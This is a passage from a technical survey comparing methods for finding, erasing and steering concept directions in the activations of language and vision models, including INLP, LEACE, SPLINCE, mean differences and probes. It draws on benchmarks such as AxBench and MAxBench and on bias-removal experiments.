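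Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a network uses a property to make its predictions. The method removes the property from the activations, runs the rest of the network on the result and measures how much worse the predictions become. For comparison, it also removes the same number of random directions. If removing those worsens the predictions just as much, the drop is not evidence that the network was using the property.

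The original experiments removed properties with INLP. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of them on BERT and also tried two other erasers. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the average for that class minus the average for all the others. The properties were a word's grammatical relation to other words (41 classes) and its part of speech in a fine version (45 classes) and a coarse one (12). Unedited, BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy. In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy after removing the property, and the second is the accuracy after removing as many random directions:

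| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing the directions INLP found. This is probably because INLP used 779 projections for grammatical relations and 765 for fine parts of speech. The standard BERT model has only 768 dimensions, so removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions, and removing as many random directions did no harm. The drops after these two methods are therefore much better evidence that BERT uses these properties.

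LEACE reduced accuracy less than mean projection did in all three cases, although newly trained linear probes performed about equally badly after either edit. For grammatical relations, the gap in accuracy was seven points. Much of that gap presumably arose because mean projection removed unrelated information that LEACE kept, as expected from the mathematics. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues still recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less computation.

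They also gave the correct grammatical labels back to the edited network. Accuracy reached about 97% for every property after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP, it reached only 87% for grammatical relations and 92% for fine parts of speech, which suggests that INLP had destroyed other information as well. The more precise erasers also showed more clearly where BERT relies on parts of speech. When mean projection removed the coarse classes, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but did not fall on verbs, whereas INLP lowered accuracy on verbs by ten points.

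Another way to test whether a model uses a direction is to swap the component along it between two inputs, as distributed alignment search does. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tried this in the language model GPT-J with pairs of sentences that differed only in "her" and "his". Swapping along a probe's direction did little to shift the model's predictions toward those for the other sentence. Swapping along RLACE's direction worked much better, and partly worked in French even though the training sentences were all in English. Fabien later cautioned that projecting out the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

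### Comparisons with gradient-based editing

Gradient-based methods change each activation vector step by step until a probe predicts a different value of the concept, rather than removing a fixed direction. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared three such methods with INLP and RLACE in BERT. They used sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", and edited BERT's representation of whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural. The edit should not change how BERT represents the number of the other noun ("keys").

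They measured both effects with separate probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent. Completeness is how closely the probe's prediction for the subject matches the goal of the edit, and selectivity is how little the prediction for the other noun changes. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean. The table shows results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activations to the opposite side of the boundary instead of removing the direction.

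| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (gradient-based) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (gradient-based) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD (gradient-based) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP, 8 directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, 33 directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in its earlier layers.

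Canby and colleagues also conclude that replacing a concept's value is far more reliable than removing it, but on their measure removal can score low even when it works. They did not retrain the probes after the edit, and they count removal as complete only if the old probe gives "singular" and "plural" a probability of 50% each. If p is the probability of "singular", completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. A probe that answered "singular" with 85% confidence for every sentence would give a completeness of 0.30, even though its answers would contain no information about the subject. The low scores for INLP and RLACE therefore don't show that a newly trained classifier could still detect the subject's number. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has a number, so removal may produce activations unlike any the probes had seen.

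The project page *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms* describes a similar comparison in CLIP, using synthetic images in which layout, shape and stroke vary independently. INLP lowered the probe's accuracy, but a classifier of the images still worked well, so enough of the concept remained for the classifier to use. RLACE lowered the accuracy of both the probe and the classifier. Gradient-based editing was best at changing a concept to a chosen value.

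The conditions favoured RLACE, however, because it removed up to 15 directions while INLP removed only one. INLP was limited to one because removing more destroyed all three concepts. Layout and shape each have three possible values, whose group averages normally form a triangle, and removing a single direction cannot make all three corners coincide. RLACE was also sensitive to its settings, and 75,000 iterations often gave a worse result than 10,000.

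### What nonlinear classifiers recover

Linear erasure makes the group averages equal, but the groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose an activation is 0 for negative examples and −1 or 1 with equal probability for positive examples. Both groups average 0, so the activation linearly guards the concept. But its square is 0 for negative examples and 1 for positive ones, so a classifier that can compute squares can tell them apart without error.

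Nonlinear classifiers find such differences in real data. After the 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. After RLACE, a neural network and a nonlinear SVM both exceeded 90% accuracy.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same in vision models. They used LEACE to erase CelebA face attributes from four backbones (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images). On the photographs used to compute the eraser, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the backbone, because LEACE estimates the averages from a sample. Small neural networks had combined AUCs between 0.86 and 0.90.

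A linear eraser is therefore safest just before a linear layer. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend passing the edited activations only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer. If the eraser is applied in a middle layer, later layers could recover the concept, much as the small neural networks did.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP to nonlinear classifiers. Let f(h) be the log-odds that a neural network assigns to the concept, and let g be the gradient of f at h. Each step changes the activations to

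h' = h − f(h)g / (g·g)

If f were linear, this step would land exactly on the classifier's decision boundary. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the step is the same as orthogonal projection. For a neural network, g varies between inputs, so the method does not produce a single concept direction.

### Attributes that remain readable within a task class

Even a linear classifier may be able to detect an erased concept when it is limited to part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender might be undetectable across all the biographies but still detectable among the nurses. To reduce this problem, they trained each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

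The earlier example of gender and profession shows how this happens. The first activation is 1 for men and −1 for women, the second is 1 for professors and −1 for everyone else, and the two agree for 80% of people. LEACE sets the first activation to zero and changes the second to h₂ − 0.6h₁:

| Person | Second activation before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 1 | 0.4 |
| Female professor | 1 | 1.6 |
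| Other man | −1 | −1.6 |
| Other woman | −1 | −0.4 |

After the edit, men and women both average 0. But among professors, every woman scores higher than every man, so anyone who knows the profession can infer gender from the score. The edit has also reduced the gap between the two most common groups, male professors and women who are not professors, from 2 to 0.8, so noise would make them harder to distinguish.

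He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear erasure. If the task and the attribute are correlated, no edit can equalise the attribute's averages both overall and within each task class unless it also removes all linear information about the task.

They tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute was a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. The main backbone was RAD-DINO, which learned from chest X-rays. He and colleagues also propose TC-LEACE, which removes the average difference between images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis. The table gives AUCs on new images:

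| What the classifier predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among all patients | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| The same, linear classifier only | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The diagnosis alone predicts whether a tube is present with an AUC of 0.89. After LEACE, the activations alone gave an AUC of only 0.80, so an audit of all patients together would find no leak beyond the diagnosis, but comparing patients with the same diagnosis reveals one. The same pattern appeared with DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, although their AUCs within a diagnosis were lower, at 0.67 and 0.65.

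Most of this leak comes from nonlinear recovery, and only a small part from the conflict that the theorem describes. Computing LEACE on the test images removes the sampling error. When He and colleagues did this, a linear classifier reached AUCs of only 0.56 and 0.53 within the two diagnoses. With TC-LEACE, these fell to about chance. On CelebA, the AUC after LEACE differed by only 0.003 on average between all faces and faces in the same task class, across 85 pairs of attributes.

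TC-LEACE's clearer benefit is to performance on the task. It reduced the linear classifier's loss on pneumothorax from 0.18 to 0.04, but left the tube easier to predict among all patients. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly correlated, the benefit appeared only in the most strongly correlated third of pairs. Over all pairs, it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The X-ray result is also a single case, and each test set had only 34 images that show a tube but no pneumothorax.

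An existing method for medical images made the leak worse. It uses each image's label to subtract the average difference between the groups. After this edit, a neural network detected tubes within a diagnosis with an AUC 0.07 to 0.14 higher than on the unedited activations. EleutherAI advised against training deep networks on label-dependent edits because of this danger.

### Protecting the task during erasure

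SPLINCE (first called SPLICE) is designed to erase a concept without hurting performance on a chosen task. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) start from LEACE's requirement that the edited activations have no covariance with the concept. They also require the activations' covariance with the task label to stay exactly the same, and choose the smallest edit that meets both requirements.

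In the example above, LEACE reduces the average second activation of professors from 1 to 0.64. SPLINCE divides h₂ − 0.6h₁ by 0.64, which restores the average to 1, and sets the first activation to 0.6 times the result. A profession classifier that the user can't retrain then receives a signal of the usual strength. But both edited activations still depend only on h₂ − 0.6h₁, as they do after LEACE, and gender is still perfectly readable among professors.

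Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions after retraining a linear classifier without regularisation. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with a penalty on large weights. In the X-ray experiments, the AUC of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

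SPLINCE helps most when the task and the concept are strongly correlated. Holstege and colleagues selected biographies so that being a professor matched being male 90% of the time. On these biographies, LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance with the profession, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by design. With a retrained, regularised classifier, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE as the correlation grew. On the full set of biographies, with 28 professions and weaker correlations, the two were equally accurate.

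Holstege and colleagues also edited the last layer of three Llama language models, without retraining, to stop the models from choosing "he" or "she" by stereotype (as with "plumber") while keeping factual gender (as with "waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. After LEACE the factor was 0.85, and after SPLINCE it was 0.79, where 1 would mean no effect. For factual gender, the factor was 15.7 originally, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE thus increased the model's reliance on factual gender instead of preserving it at its original level. When they edited the last nine layers, the factor rose to 78.

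Preserving task information requires task labels and can change the activations more than LEACE does. When three Llama models had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to, applying SPLINCE to the last layer gave the best accuracy in two of them. Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell as Holstege and colleagues applied SPLINCE to more layers, possibly because SPLINCE had to preserve the activations' covariance with 40 professions at once.

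## Comparisons in language models

Most comparisons of concept directions in language models test whether a direction detects a concept in text, or whether adding it makes the model write about the concept. Few test removal, and a direction that works well for adding a concept may work poorly for removing it. Suppose a direction is 45 degrees from the mean difference. Adding 1.4 times as much of it moves the activations just as far along the mean difference, so a researcher who tunes the multiple will hardly notice the error. Tuning can't compensate in the same way when the direction is projected out, because projection has no multiple, and 71% of the gap between the group averages remains.

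### Tokens, layers and judges

The image benchmarks used one vector per photograph. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector for each token at each layer, so a 100-token review in a 24-layer model produces 2,400 vectors. Researchers have to choose which vectors to use to compute a direction and which to edit.

The best way to find a concept direction varies with the concept. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes to recognise environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news. Activations at the last token worked best for environmental topics, while taking each activation's maximum over all tokens worked best for social and governance topics. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar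 and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. The best prompt wording, tokens to read and model all differed between the two benchmarks.

Ribeiro and colleagues also made pairs of programs that differ only in one bug, much like the counterfactual pairs in the image experiments. On one benchmark, the resulting direction separated such pairs accurately but didn't help rank the benchmark's own candidate programs. A direction from exact pairs can therefore be too specific to the edit that produced the pairs.

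In every pretrained model that Jiang (2026) studied in *Refit the Probe*, the layer where a probe read a variable best came several layers after the one where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

When researchers add a direction, they often have another language model score the resulting text. *MAxBench* acknowledges that such judges don't always agree with people. Beaglehole and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, by running 15 programs it had given full marks. Fourteen worked, and the other needed one brace deleted. But a judge rates only what the researchers ask about, usually whether the text is fluent, on topic and about the concept, so its scores can miss other damage, such as damage to the model's knowledge of unrelated facts.

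### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and addition but not removal. It used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each layer. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses as negative examples.

To test addition, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it followed everyday instructions. A judge gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. A response with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 3/(1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. Wu and colleagues chose the best multiple for each concept and method using half of the instructions and reported the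 scores on the other half.

| Method | Detection (average AUC) | Adding (average score, 0 to 2) | Adding, range over the four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.158–0.322 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.091–0.108 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.401–0.633 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUC | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.132–0.186 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 | 0.117–0.134 |
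| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.140–0.191 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 | 0.083–0.128 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698–1.075 |

The mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1 showed no statistically significant difference in how well they detected concepts. When their directions were added to the model's representations, the mean difference scored more than twice as high as the probe, and ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference. ReFT-r1 has an advantage on this test because its training makes responses that contain the concept more probable, which is close to what the test measures. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than adding any direction.

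The sparse autoencoder results also show that better detection does not always improve steering. Choosing the feature with the highest AUC on the training examples, instead of the one whose description matched the concept, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' weak performance to poor feature descriptions.

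The detection test was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma's activations, had an AUC of 0.914. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a direction could pick up a difference in writing style as well as the concept. The test set partly controls for this, because some of its negatives are texts by GPT-4o mini that use a related word in another sense.

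### Why pairing matters for principal components

LAT did badly in *AxBench*, which paired the examples at random. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares the mean difference with the first principal component of differences between matched pairs, for 17 concepts in six models. The mean difference did better in all six models, but its average AUC was only 0.007 higher.

The formula for the principal component explains why the two can come so close. Without centring, the first component of the paired differences is the unit vector v that maximises

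v·Cv + (v·μ)²

where μ is the average difference and C is the covariance of the differences. If the pairs differ mainly in the concept, the second term dominates and v points along μ, which is the mean difference. With random pairs, the first term dominates, as brightness did in the striped example. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tests only detection, so it doesn't show whether such small differences in direction matter for removal.

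### Concepts with many values

*AxBench* treats a concept as present or absent. *MAxBench* tests whether a single direction is enough for concepts with many values. It compares ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models. Like *AxBench*, it tests adding concepts but not removing them.

Several of the methods return an affine subspace, which is the set of points

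s = b + Lq

The columns of L are directions, q says how far to move along each of them, and the offset b is the average activation for the concept. The benchmark draws random points s from the subspace and moves the model's activations towards them:

h' = (1 − α)h + αs

The judge then scores the text as in *AxBench*. A fourth score measures variety, so a method that only produces text about lions scores low on the concept "animals". The table gives the harmonic mean of the four scores, again from 0 to 2, averaged over the concepts.

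| Way of adding the concept | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine, from mean differences between values | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Affine, from principal components | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Affine, from a linear probe | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
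| Single mean difference | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Random points around the offset | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

Affine subspaces did better than single directions in every model, and *MAxBench* attributes much of their advantage to the offset. Setting the offset b to zero lowered the scores in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the offset did nearly as well as the affine methods, although they used none of the directions in L. Such points did very badly in the other three models, so the directions mattered there too.

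The directions in L scored similarly whether they came from mean differences, principal components or a probe. Within any model, the three methods' scores differed by at most 0.10, while each method's score varied by 0.1 to 0.5 between concepts and samples of training data. The ranking of the other methods depended on the model. The mixture of factor analysers, which divides the activation space into thousands of local regions and picks the one that best fits the concept, was the best method after prompting in Qwen but scored below the single mean difference in Llama. Prompting ranked first in the three larger models and near the bottom in the smallest.

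For "days", the benchmark also included a curve fitted through the average activations of the seven days. In Gemma-3-27B this curve scored 1.93, ahead of prompting at 1.87. In Llama it scored 1.71, behind the affine methods at about 1.8.

ReFT-r1 scored below the single mean difference in all four models, though it scored higher in *AxBench*. Differences in steering may partly explain this. *AxBench* adds a tuned positive multiple of the direction, as ReFT-r1's training does. *MAxBench* draws the multiple from a normal distribution around zero, so for a single direction, about half of the multiples are negative and steer away from the concept. *MAxBench* also replaces part of h instead of adding to it, which loses the benefit of the original activations. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well either direction works in its usual role.

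### Recursive feature machines and plain probes

Recursive feature machines take their directions from a nonlinear predictor's gradients. Beaglehole and colleagues tested them for detection and addition. For detection, they applied a predictor at every layer and combined the results. They report that on all four hallucination tests, the best activation-based method included a recursive feature machine. But four of the eight combinations they tried there included one, which made this result more likely to occur by chance.

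The margins between methods were often tiny. The comparison on TruthGen, a set of truthful and untruthful answers, used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In each of three models, the best combination with a recursive feature machine scored at most 0.003 higher than the best one without. Combining layers made a larger difference. Another test measured whether detectors trained on question answering could spot hallucinations in general. Using a single layer, a recursive feature machine was right 82.0% of the time and linear regression 78.6%. Combining all layers raised these figures to 84.6% and 84.0%.

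Beaglehole and colleagues tested addition by steering two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. Recursive feature machines got the highest ratings, followed by linear and logistic regression, then the mean difference. Principal components produced no valid translations. All the methods did about equally well at translating between human languages. The classifiers' lead over the mean difference on programs contradicts *AxBench*, where the mean difference did much better than the probe. The two papers differ in the concepts, the layers edited and the judge's instructions, and neither isolates the cause of the conflicting results.

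Recursive feature machines can also learn from graded labels. Beaglehole and colleagues computed a sentiment direction from product reviews rated one to five stars. By varying how much of this direction they added, they produced reviews with ratings between the extremes. They present this as an advantage over methods that need two groups. The pattern-based CAV also accepts graded labels, but they didn't test it.

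Hazenoot and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that plain probes recognised topics better than recursive feature machines. They used four models and three topics, with 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences per topic. The probe was more accurate in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by 4.3 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

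However, Hazenoot and colleagues gave the probe an advantage by training a second classifier to weight each layer's probe. They weighted all layers equally when they scored sentences with the recursive feature machine's directions. Beaglehole and colleagues had trained a predictor to combine the layers for both methods. Across seven wordings of the prompt for one topic, accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points for the recursive feature machine and by 3 to 5 for the probe, so the wording could affect accuracy more than the choice of method.

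Neither paper projected the directions out, so the case for using recursive feature machines to remove concepts remains untested.

### Removing sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared five ways of finding a direction for positive versus negative sentiment. They computed the directions from templated film reviews that differed only in their adjective and verb. One method used k-means to split the activations into two clusters without labels, then took the difference between the clusters' centres. Another, distributed alignment search (DAS), trained a direction so that swapping the activations' components along it between a positive and a negative review would reverse the model's classification of the film.

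The first two columns of figures below are for the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Word accuracy is how often GPT-4 labeled the words scoring highest along the direction as positive and those scoring lowest as negative. The last two columns show how often a swap reversed Pythia-1.4B's classification, first on template reviews with new adjectives and then on real reviews.

| Direction | Cosine similarity with the mean difference | Word accuracy | Verdicts reversed, template | Verdicts reversed, real reviews |
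|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.87 | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 1.00 | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 0.95 | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.01 | – | 0.0% | 0.6% |

DAS was far better than the other methods at reversing verdicts. It was trained to do this, but only on the template, so memorisation alone doesn't explain its lead on real reviews. There are still signs of overfitting. When Tigges and colleagues let DAS swap two or three dimensions instead of one, the share of real reviews whose verdicts it reversed fell to 49.0% and 39.4% respectively.

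Swapping replaces one sentiment with another without removing sentiment. To test removal, Tigges and colleagues projected the DAS direction out of every token at every layer in the larger Pythia-2.8B. They used real reviews that the model had classified correctly and that contained at least one comma. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

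They then removed the direction only at the commas, which lowered accuracy to 82%. The model had evidently copied the sentiment of each phrase onto the comma after it, so an engineer who edited only the emotive words would leave a usable copy at the commas. Replacing the commas' entire activations with the average comma activation lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 81%, so almost all of the commas' contribution to the classification lay along that direction.

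This is good evidence that the DAS direction affects the model's verdicts, but it doesn't show that DAS is the best method for removal. The test didn't include the other directions or check whether a new probe could still detect sentiment afterward. The cosine similarities suggest that one could. In GPT-2 Small, projecting out the DAS direction would leave √(1 − 0.87²), or 49%, of the gap between the average positive and negative adjective. Projecting out the logistic regression direction would leave 13%, and projecting out the mean difference would leave none.

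### The Utility experiments

A 2023 experiment compared directions on detection, addition and removal in Llama-2-7b-chat. It used the Utility dataset, which consists of pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. In one pair, someone forgets to wear a mask when visiting either a nursing home or a pet store.

Logistic regression was the best detector and picked the more pleasant scenario about 83% of the time. The activations for the word "Love" minus those for "Hate", a direction that needs no training data, reached about 78%. Even random directions reached about 60%. Adding the directions from most methods could make the model's continuations more positive or more negative, as rated by a separate sentiment classifier. Logistic regression did significantly worse at this than the other methods in later layers.

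To test removal, the researchers projected out each direction and trained a new linear classifier on scenarios they hadn't used to compute it. Only the mean difference and the first principal component of the paired differences removed much of the information, and the mean difference did about as well as LEACE. Logistic regression had given the best detector, but removing its direction didn't lower the new classifier's accuracy, as the mathematics predicts. Removing "Love" minus "Hate" didn't lower it either.

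The mean difference and LEACE brought accuracy all the way down to 50% only when the researchers trained the new classifier on the scenarios used for the removal. They didn't measure damage to the model's other abilities, so the experiment shows which directions remove the concept but not whether removing them affects anything else.

In this experiment the logistic regression direction had a low cosine similarity with all the others, whereas in the sentiment study it was almost identical to the mean difference. The number of examples may explain why the results differ. The sentiment directions in GPT-2 Small came from 60 adjectives, too few to learn how activations vary together in 768 dimensions. The Utility directions came from nearly 7,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions.

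### A later test with refitted probes

Jiang ran the closest later check on the Utility result, but used different tasks and tested only probe directions. The models had to track a simple quantity as they read, such as the number of open brackets or whether the number of ones so far was odd. Jiang projected a probe's direction out of the representations and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

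Jiang explains this with a layer that stores a value y twice, as (y, y). A probe may read only the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction gives (0, y), and a new probe reads the second copy. The mean difference points along (1, 1), so projecting it out removes both copies. Jiang doesn't test this and uses iterative nullspace projection instead.

The change of method reversed some conclusions about what the models use. In a pretrained Mamba model, deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 0.02%, which would suggest that the model did not use the variable. Deleting all the directions that nullspace projection found removed almost all of the model's accuracy. In the two main pretrained models, deleting such subspaces reduced accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

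### Comparison with image models

The mean difference beat the probe at removing concepts in the Utility experiments and at adding them in *AxBench*. It also beat the classifiers at removing watermarks from photographs. The clearest exception among the image tests is CelebA, where the SVM caused far less collateral damage than the mean difference. This doesn't contradict the Utility result, because the CelebA test measured only how much else changed, while the Utility experiments measured only how much of the concept remained.

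The methods rank differently at detection in vision and language models. The SVM was the better detector on CelebA, while the probe and the mean difference performed equally well in *AxBench*. CelebA's attributes often occur together, so a classifier probably has more interference from other concepts to remove than in *AxBench*, where the negatives are ordinary responses to a mixture of instructions.

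Methods that use principal components depend more on whether the data are paired than on whether they are images or text. LAT removed watermarks well only with counterfactual pairs, and the same kind of method did well in language models only with matched pairs.

Sparse autoencoders look much better in the vision benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues than in *AxBench*. One reason is that *AxBench* uses a single feature for each concept, while the better vision methods combine many. *AxBench* also gives higher steering scores to directions that strongly affect the output, while the vision benchmark's measure of collateral damage favors directions with a weak effect.

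*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares a probe with a mean difference more directly, using a single parameter to move gradually from one to the other. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, results improved steadily as the parameter moved towards the mean difference. In the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, the mean difference caused less collateral damage than the SVM on this dataset with only two of the three backbones.
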